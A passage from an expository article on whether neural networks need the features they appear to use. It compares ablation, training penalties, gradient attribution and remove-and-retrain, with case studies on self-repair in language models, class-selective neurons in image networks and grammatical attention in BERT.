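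Chen and colleagues make a more general argument against relying on deletion. Before their penalty experiment, the evidence that BERT needs grammatical attention was that some heads follow grammar and that pruning those heads hurt the model more than pruning others. Chen and colleagues reply that the heads researchers observed may be side effects of training, and that a model's failure to recover from a deletion doesn't show that it relied on what was deleted. A behaviour might develop early in training and then lose its purpose, like the human tailbone, while other parts of the network keep generating and cancelling information around it. Removing it would upset that balance and harm the model, even though the output no longer depended on it.

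A third small network, the *cancelling network*, is an example. Its output is $y + v - u$, where $v$ and $u$ are always equal, so they cancel. Their shared value is +1 or −1 at random, unrelated to $y$. Deleting $v$ alone leaves $y - u$ and a loss of 1, four times the damage that deleting $h_1$ does in the shared-load network. Deleting both doesn't increase the loss. Penalising $v$ doesn't harm the output either, since training can shrink $u$ along with it.

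Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that grammatical attention is a vestige as a reason for doubt, but they do not show that it is one. They found that, across random seeds, runs with more of this attention were not more capable. But when they penalised the attention during training, the results supported its importance.

Deletion has an advantage over a penalty when the feature is a side effect. If no later layer uses the feature, deleting it from the finished network doesn't hurt performance, but penalizing it during training still can, as with the engine's heat. The rule that ideal suppression never hurts performance more than ablation doesn't apply here, because no setting of the weights keeps the useful mechanism without the side effect. Comparing the two results is therefore more informative than using only one.

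### Need without harm

Language models often perform nearly as well after researchers delete a component that seemed to matter. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, and the model converts the final total into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next word. McGrath and colleagues could therefore work out how much each layer adds directly to the top-scoring word's logit, which they call the layer's direct effect. They then replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the later layers' direct effects again.

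Overwriting an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to add more to the logit. Some late MLP layers, which process each word position separately, lowered the logit less than they had before. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. At layer 23 of 32, the overwritten layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

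*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so deleting the head raised the correct word's logit.

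Some of this repair is plain arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Deleting a head that pointed the same way as the rest shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation produces this effect most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where its direct effect was largest, $S$ fell in every case under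 zero ablation, in 98.75% of cases under mean ablation and in 90.66% under resampling.

Other repair occurs because later neurons had been partly cancelling the deleted head's output, not because a backup component takes over. If a head adds $x$ to the logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the two together add $0.3x$. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

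Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single mechanism, this kind of standing opposition, though Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely. They had four language models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the dose to those neurons and tracked what later components contributed. The contributions followed straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat up to some dose and then rise. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these changed in the opposite direction to the neurons they depended on.

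As the original signal weakened and then reversed, the contributions of many of these opposing components crossed zero and began to support the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the tasks and measures differ. The straight lines hold only within the range of activations that the paired statements produce, so emergency behaviour is still possible under more extreme deletions.

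Components also often oppose each other in intact networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training continued. Deleting a layer in such a network also changes the correction that the next layer would have made to it.

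### Deleting several parts at once

Deleting a component may have little effect either because a later component stops counteracting it or because a backup replaces much of its contribution. Deleting the second component as well can distinguish these cases. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. If a later neuron had been subtracting $0.7x$ and stopped when the head was removed, removing that neuron too makes no further difference. If a previously silent backup began adding $0.7x$, removing it too increases the total drop in the logit to $x$.

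The name task has backups of this kind. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that do most to supply the right name, and its margin over the wrong name changed by only 0.28 from the original 2.57. Removing those heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues look for backups without knowing them in advance by measuring how deleting each candidate head changes the output, first with the main heads present and then with them removed. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network alone. When they removed the main heads but froze the selected backups at their original outputs, the margin dropped sharply, which confirms that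 these heads were responsible for the repair.

They also prove that no score computed on one component at a time in the intact network can always find a backup. To see why, suppose the two-copy network has a third unit that also equals $y$ but connects to nothing. This idle unit has the same activation as $h_1$, and slightly changing or deleting either one does not change the output. The two units differ only after $h_2$ is deleted, when deleting $h_1$ damages the output and deleting the idle unit does not.

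In activation patching, the direction of the test matters for the same reason. Researchers can put a corrupted value into a normal run and see what breaks, or put a normal value into a corrupted run and see what recovers. In the two-copy network, setting one unit to zero breaks nothing, but restoring one unit after both are gone recovers everything. Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace the gap between the two measurements to interactions between the component and the rest of the model, which grow with the size of the change and the curvature of the later computation. On a task where the two sentences differ only in singular and plural, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

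Deleting features one at a time can miss their importance as a group. In *Features have life history*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They identified 51 features in Pythia-160M that formed early in training and persisted. These seemed no more important than others when deleted individually, but deleting them together raised the loss by 0.90, while deleting a matched group of narrower features changed it by −0.01. The contrast was weaker in the larger Pythia-410M (0.52 against 0.24), so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models.

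In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network whose important and redundant parts were known in advance. Simple scores such as weight size, gradients and single deletions were enough to find the critical units. Deleting units in pairs also found the redundant ones, but even this did not reliably find units that work only in combination.

There are soon too many combinations of heads to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and more than $10^{43}$ sets in all. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of main heads that is already known. Training with a penalty avoids it because the penalty penalizes every copy it measures at the same time, and gradient descent is left to look for a substitute.

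### What a gradient measures

Multiplying a component's gradient by the size of a proposed change gives an estimate of the effect without carrying the change out. For a component with activation $n$ on the original input and $n'$ on another input, *attribution patching* estimates the effect of activation patching as

$$\hat I = (n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial n},$$

where $F$ is the measured output and the gradient comes from the original run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, so testing them one at a time is out of the question. They use the estimates as a filter and then patch the highest-scoring components for real.

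The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the simplest counterexample, the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the estimated effect of setting $x$ to zero is also zero. But doing so takes the output from 1 to 0. The unit is *saturated*: a slightly larger or smaller input would make no difference, while having no input would make all the difference. Attention heads can saturate in the same way, because once nearly all of a head's attention rests on one word, small changes hardly move it. Kramár and colleagues found that this caused many of the important components that attribution patching missed.

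They traced other misses to cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated net effect is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Later layers often counteract earlier ones, so near-cancellation is probably not rare.

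The gradient of the loss can also fail to show that a feature matters, because it is zero at the loss's minimum. In the shared-load network, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_1$ is zero, although deleting $h_1$ raises the loss by 0.25. The gradient of the output with respect to $h_1$ is 1, which correctly predicts that deleting $h_1$ will halve the output.

*Integrated gradients* deal with saturation by following the slope along the whole path from a reference input $x^0$ to the actual input $x$:

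$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the saturated function with $x = 2$ and a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the change in input, 2, gives 1, exactly the change in output. The attributions to all the inputs add up to the total change in output. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) lists this property, called completeness, among the method's attractions. But choosing the reference raises the same difficulty as choosing a replacement value for ablation.

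Completeness doesn't show whether anything could replace a component. The table shows the results of applying each method to the three small networks, with zero as both the reference and the replacement value. The gradient columns are for the output when $y$ and $v$ are both 1.

| Network | Gradient, one unit | Integrated gradient, one unit | Delete one | Delete both | Penalise one fully | Penalise both fully |
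|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared load | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancelling ($v$, then $v$ and $u$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients attribute half of the output to each unit in both the shared-load and the two-copy network, although deleting a unit does harm in only one of them. They also give the useless $v$ the highest score in the table. These attributions are correct, since $v$ adds 1 to the output and $u$ subtracts it. But they describe how this particular network computes its answer, and another network could compute the same answer without either unit.

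### Deleting and then retraining

Training the network on data with the deletion already made should reduce the harm from unfamiliar activations. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried this with the inputs of image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), was designed to grade attribution methods. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, replaced the top-ranked fraction with the average colour in both the training and the test images, trained new networks from scratch, and measured how far accuracy fell. If the attribution method is good, removing its top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

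The random control turned out to be the most striking part. An ordinary network classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels and tested a network that had never seen such pictures, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. So retraining recovered about five sixths of the damage, and a simple deletion test would have greatly exaggerated how much the task depends on those pixels. (Retraining does two things here: it makes grey pixels familiar, and it lets the network find new uses for the pixels that remain. The experiment doesn't separate them.)

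Hooker and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those inputs had mattered. With retraining, it held until they had removed 75% of the inputs and started removing the informative ones. The formula for the data suggests that this happens because all the inputs share a common source of noise, so a fitted model can use the uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the rest. Deleting them disrupts the subtraction, much as deleting $v$ disrupts the cancelling network, but a retrained model can subtract the noise using the remaining inputs.

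On the real images, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking at finding pixels whose removal would lower a retrained network's accuracy. That doesn't prove they were wrong about the original network, because if neighbouring pixels carry the same information, the original may rely on one while a retrained network uses another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative, but that if accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been either uninformative or duplicated by others. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent blurriness bias in remove-and-retrain scores.

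Training under a penalty applies the same idea inside the network, with two differences. ROAR removes its target completely, while a penalty only discourages the feature and may leave some of it. A network retrained under ROAR also can't recover a missing pixel, though it may estimate it from the neighbours. A penalised network still receives all of its input, so it can rebuild the feature in a form that the penalty doesn't measure. Researchers can also erase a concept from the activations of a trained network, which is closer to ablation and has its own problems.

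### Reading the results together

Each method goes wrong in a different way, so a disagreement between them often narrows down the explanation. In the table below, "costly" means that task performance drops, and "free" means that it doesn't.

| Deletion | Gradient of the output | Penalty | Likely explanations | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Large | Costly | The network uses the feature, and training found no cheap substitute | Sham penalty; more training runs |
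| Costly | Large | Free | The feature is replaceable or vestigial, or the deletion wrote an unfamiliar value | Replace it with the best constant; delete its suspected partners too |
| Free | Small | Costly | There are several copies, the feature is an unavoidable side effect, or the penalty damaged something else | Delete the copies together; sham penalty |
| Free | Small | Free | The feature is irrelevant, or its function survives in a form that the penalty misses | Look for the function elsewhere in the penalised network |
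| Costly | Near zero | Either | The unit is saturated, or direct and indirect effects nearly cancel | Integrated gradients; block one path at a time |
| Free | Large | Either | Later layers make up for a large change but not for a small one | Freeze the later layers and delete again |

The methods are comparable only if they target the same feature. Deleting one attention head and penalising a pattern of attention across all the heads test different features, so their results may disagree for that reason alone. The methods should also use the same performance measure. In the shared-load network, each unit contributes half the output, so there is no interaction when we measure the size of the output. Squaring the error makes the units appear to interact, because deleting either one raises the squared error by 0.25 and deleting both raises it by 1.

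If deleting a feature hurts performance but penalising it during training does not, the penalty result is stronger evidence about what the task needs, provided the penalty removed the feature. The opposite case, where the penalty hurts performance but deletion does not, is harder to settle. Copies of the feature, side effects, collateral damage and poor optimisation can all produce it, and deleting the feature and its copies together can directly confirm only the first explanation.

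## Do image networks need neurons that respond to single classes?

In a network trained to classify pictures, many neurons respond more strongly to one class than to the others, even in layers far from the output. Researchers have often used such neurons to explain how the network works. Leavitt and Morcos ran the clearest direct test of whether the network needs them. They penalised class selectivity throughout a network, repeated every setting with 20 random seeds, and checked whether any selectivity had escaped the penalty. They also ran the experiment rewarding selectivity instead of penalising it.

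### What deleting selective neurons had shown

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each neuron was and then set neurons to zero one at a time. If selective neurons did the important work, deleting them should have hurt most. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. (In these image networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel, which applies one filter at every position in the picture.)

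Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to single classes. They studied a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, in which one neuron responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over the classes, so a 23-point drop in one of them lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deleting that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting random directions did less class-specific damage than deleting neurons.

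The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to particular classes fairly well. The bed neuron may still be replaceable, and one of their side experiments is slight evidence of this. They trained a network while randomly silencing half the channels in its last convolutional layer. Deleting single neurons there did much less class-specific damage than in the ordinary network, though deleting neurons in the layer below did more. The network's accuracy was also 2% lower.

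### Adding selectivity to the loss

Leavitt and Morcos took their selectivity index from Morcos and colleagues. For each neuron, they averaged the activation over the picture and then over all pictures of a class, and computed

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean response to the neuron's favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ the mean response to all the others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its favourite class as to the rest.

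The class selectivity index measures something slightly weaker than its name suggests. With 200 classes, a neuron that responds equally to ten of them and never to the others has an index of 0.91, although its response does not distinguish among the ten. A neuron that responds equally to exactly half of the classes has an index of 0.34. The penalty therefore acts on neurons that are inactive for many classes, not only on those that respond to a single class.

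The penalty is a strength λ times the average index, taken first within each layer and then across layers so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. Leavitt and Morcos call this coefficient α and make it negative to discourage selectivity. They excluded the output layer because each of its units has to represent one class.

### Accuracy rose, held steady and then fell

Leavitt and Morcos found that accuracy fell, stayed the same or rose, depending on the network and the strength of the penalty. They had set out all three outcomes beforehand.

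| Network and pictures | Selectivity without the penalty | Selectivity with the penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
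| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, suppressing selectivity at λ = 1 raised the accuracy of ResNet18 (a standard 18-layer network) from 51.57% to 53.60%, with uncertainties below 0.2 points. The gain disappeared at λ = 3, and once average selectivity fell below about 0.10, further suppression increasingly reduced accuracy.

A penalty can improve a network's accuracy on new pictures, which is what Leavitt and Morcos measured, even if it makes the network fit its training pictures slightly worse. In the ideal case, it can never improve the task loss on the training pictures themselves. Penalties unrelated to selectivity, such as the usual one on large weights, can also raise accuracy on new pictures. The rise is therefore weaker evidence that selectivity was harmful than it appears, and a sham penalty of matched strength would have been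 a useful comparison.

The lack of a large drop in performance is easier to interpret. ResNet20 with an average index of about 0.01 performed within roughly 2 points of the ordinary network, and poor optimisation of the penalised run would have widened that gap.

### Did the selectivity move somewhere else?

The penalised networks might have kept their class preferences but spread each one over several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

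They first used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the weighted sums of two networks' activations that match best. It gives a distance of zero if one layer is a rotated copy of another. Networks trained the same way still differ because of their random seeds, so they measured the distances among the 20 penalised networks (190 pairs) and compared them with the distances between penalised and ordinary networks (400 pairs). If the penalty had only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should have been similar. Instead, the penalised networks were further from the ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength for ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest for ResNet18.

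This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but not that it removed class preferences. They tested that more directly by searching each layer for the rotation of the activations with the highest selectivity index, then measuring that index on different pictures. As the penalty grew stronger, the highest index they could find fell. They describe this index as an upper bound, but a search by gradient descent can miss the best rotation, so it shows only that at least this much selectivity was recoverable.

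Adding a constant to all of a neuron's responses also lowers the index, even though the next layer can subtract it. A neuron that responds 3 to one class and 1 to the rest has an index of 0.5. Adding 10 to every response makes these 13 and 11, and the index drops to 0.08. Two of the paper's checks make this unlikely to explain the whole effect. The search for the best rotation subtracts each direction's lowest value before computing the index, which removes any such constant. Leavitt and Morcos also measured the share of a neuron's most strongly activating pictures that come from a single class. Adding a constant doesn't change which pictures those are, but the penalty lowered this share as well. Added constants may still explain part of the index's drop to near zero.

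At every penalty strength, some selectivity could still be recovered from the last two convolutional layers. Part of it has to be there, because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the final activations. The weights for "cat" minus the weights for "dog" therefore define a direction that puts most cat pictures on one side and most dog pictures on the other. Any network that classifies well must have such directions, but it doesn't need individual neurons that line up with them.

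When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only some of the layers, the results were consistent with this. Suppressing it in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Suppressing it in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of penalty strengths, and made ResNet20 worse.

### Rewarding selectivity instead

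Leavitt and Morcos then rewarded selective neurons during training instead of penalizing them. Accuracy fell significantly at the smallest reward they tried, 0.1, and in ResNet18 it dropped to about 25% at a reward of 5. At a strength of 2, networks penalized for selectivity were 6% more accurate than networks rewarded for it.

They ruled out two simple explanations for the lost accuracy. The first was that the reward shrank the network's capacity, since it left many neurons in ResNet20 permanently inactive. Switching to a type of neuron that cannot become permanently inactive brought all of them back but recovered little of the accuracy. The second was that neurons reached a high index by staying inactive for nearly every picture. But at a reward of 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5% in accuracy, most neurons still responded to over 80% of the pictures.

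Extreme selectivity was bound to fail in the early layers. A standard ResNet18 starts with 64 channels, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so if every channel responded to only one class, at least 136 classes would produce no activity there. The damage from small increases is more surprising. The reversal also partly makes up for the missing sham penalty, since it shows that the gain in accuracy did not come from adding just any term based on the index. But it can't separate the effect of lower selectivity from the effects of other things that change when training pushes the index down.

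The two effects have opposite signs, which suggests that they are effects on generalisation. Near a minimum of the training loss, a small push in either direction should raise that loss very little. Test accuracy can rise with a push in one direction and fall with a push in the other, because training does not optimise it directly.

### "Neither sufficient nor strictly necessary"

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single neurons is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. Nobody would expect selective neurons to guarantee accuracy regardless of the rest of the network, so the finding about necessity is more informative. Necessity is also the stronger of the claims that "load-bearing" conflates, and the experiment is strong evidence against it. These networks can come within a couple of points of their usual accuracy with far less than their usual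 selectivity. The experiment doesn't settle whether they need it for those last points, because the 2 points that ResNet20 lost might be due to reduced selectivity, a side effect of the penalty, or slower training. The penalty did slow training in ResNet18, which needed up to 51 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy at moderate penalty strengths, compared with 35 without a penalty.

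An average can also hide exceptions. If neurons count equally, an average index of 0.12 could mean that 12% of them respond to a single class and the rest have no preference. At 0.01 that share falls to 1%, so the near-zero result is safer to rely on. The objection from Zhou and colleagues also applies to accuracy here, because an average loss of 2 points over ten classes could come from a 20-point loss in one class.

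The conclusion also depends on the task. The original tests used clean pictures, but in a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos applied the same penalty and tested the networks on altered pictures. Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to naturalistic changes, but higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. Selectivity might therefore help a network that has to withstand such attacks, even if it doesn't help an ordinary classifier.

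### A larger network, and an early need that may not be lasting

Ranadive and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They did not penalize the last of the network's four modules or the output layer, so their result covers only the early and intermediate layers. At λ = 1, the penalty made little difference regardless of when it started. At higher strengths, early penalties did more harm than late ones, but even at λ = 20, delaying the penalty by one pass through the data made it nearly harmless.

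That timing result extends the finding to a larger network. When the index averages around 0.3, a penalty of strength 20 adds about 6 to the loss, close to the 6.9 that a network would score by guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. A partly trained network could withstand even that penalty in its early and intermediate layers.

Ranadive and colleagues infer that selectivity is critical in the first pass, but one of their own controls makes "critical" look too strong. When they applied the penalty for only the first four passes, the network caught up by about the twentieth. When they kept the penalty on, it was still behind after 60. So the early suppression did no permanent harm. Perhaps the network needs some period in which selectivity can develop freely, but that period can come later than usual.

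The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each training batch, with 20 or more pictures per class on average. Ranadive and colleagues trained their ordinary networks on batches of 256 pictures, so most of the 1,000 classes would have been absent from any one batch. If their penalised runs worked the same way, a neuron's "favourite class" in a batch was often represented by a single picture, and the penalty discouraged neurons from responding more to one picture than to another. That might well impair learning in an untrained network for reasons unrelated to classes. This doesn't affect the finding that the late penalty was harmless, since average selectivity over 50,000 validation pictures did fall.

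### Single-purpose neurons in language models

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in language models are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% more have two related functions. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

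Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

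There is evidence that the models use these neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons studied in another Qwen model raised the loss by only 2.9%. But how few neurons a model needs depends on whether one measures their share or their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

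These measurements don't show that a language model needs single-purpose neurons. They describe finished models and leave open whether training could have produced a different arrangement that performed about as well. Class selectivity appeared throughout ordinary image networks, yet networks with far less of it did about as well. In a similar case that Cammarata describes, the original InceptionV1, an image classifier, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer, whereas 99% to 100% are interpretable in a version with the same size and training data but an improved architecture. Cammarata attributes part of the difference to weak tools, but the old network evidently classified pictures without neurons that easy to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that in very small models, changing only which minimum training reached made neurons more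 single-purpose without hurting performance.

The analogy is limited because a neuron can have one job without preferring one class. A neuron that detects wheels, for example, responds to cars, buses and bicycles. Testing whether language models need single-purpose neurons would require training a language model with a penalty on such neurons. That penalty would be hard to define, because whether a neuron has "one main job" is a judgement about meaning, with no obvious smooth formula that gradient descent could use.

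Two papers have tried something similar in order to improve models. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) started from evidence that single-concept neurons are rarer in larger models, and proposed suppressing them during training. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applied the idea to Pythia, a family of already trained language models, and ran into difficulties that any test of necessity would share. A term in the denominator of its penalty could become extremely small, which made the gradients unstable. Suppressing more neurons also meant hitting neurons that served several concepts more often, especially in the larger models. A drop in performance under such a penalty could therefore come from losing those neurons rather than the single-concept ones.

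## Does a language model need attention heads that follow grammar?

Attention is easier to penalise than single-purpose neurons, because an attention weight is already a number that changes smoothly as training adjusts the network. Chen and colleagues used this to test whether BERT needs heads that follow grammar. Suppressing grammatical attention made the model worse, especially at grammar, but rewarding it raised the loss even more. Their experiments can't show whether a model still needs this attention after training.

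### Scoring and penalising grammatical attention

A *dependency parse* links every word in a sentence, except the main one, to a single parent word that it modifies or completes. In "she builds ugly nests", the parent of *ugly* is *nests*, and the parent of *nests* is *builds*. Chen and colleagues measure how well attention follows these links by using each head to predict a word's parent. The predicted parent is whichever other word shares the largest attention weight with that word, in either direction. For each type of link, such as adjective to noun, they keep the head that predicts best. The *unlabelled attachment score* is the share of words whose parent these heads predict correctly.

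The penalty works on the same weights. For two linked words $i$ and $j$, it measures

$$\gamma(i,j) = \max_{h,l}\, \alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l}\, \alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji},$$

where $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The maximum covers every head in the network, so if one head stops following a link and another starts, the penalty stays just as high. It is less good at catching attention that is spread thinly. If one head puts a weight of 0.9 on a link, that direction adds 0.9 to the penalty, but ten heads with 0.09 each add only 0.09.

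An automatic parser supplied the links. The timing experiments used a λ of only 0.001, but the penalty is a sum over all linked pairs. A sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) contains hundreds of these pairs, so the formula can add several tenths to a loss of about 2.

### Less grammatical attention, and more

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives: suppressing grammatical attention throughout, rewarding it throughout, and suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests in which the model should give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself". Guessing scores 0.5. They also fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of general language-understanding tasks. Each number below is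 an average over three random seeds.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

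The loss alone is poor evidence that BERT needs grammatical attention. Suppressing this attention raised the loss by 0.25 at 100,000 steps, but rewarding it raised the loss by 0.62. Any strong interference with attention may raise the loss, even if it makes attention more grammatical, so the rise under suppression might come from the interference rather than the missing feature.

The grammar scores are better evidence. The model with rewarded attention had by far the worst loss but was as good at grammar as the ordinary model, while the suppressed model was worse at grammar despite having a lower loss than the rewarded one. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had about the same loss as the ordinary model had after 100,000 (1.76 against 1.77) and about the same GLUE score (0.73 against 0.74), but its BLiMP grammar score was 0.62 against 0.74. So its trouble with grammar was not just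 due to being a weaker or slower model in general. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the standard error on the 0.62 is 0.05.

The same comparison shows that much of the early damage was a delay in learning. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the suppressed model's deficit on GLUE shrank from 0.05 to 0.01, so it evidently learned other ways to do most of what those tasks require. Its deficit in loss shrank only from 0.25 to 0.21, and its deficit in grammar did not shrink.

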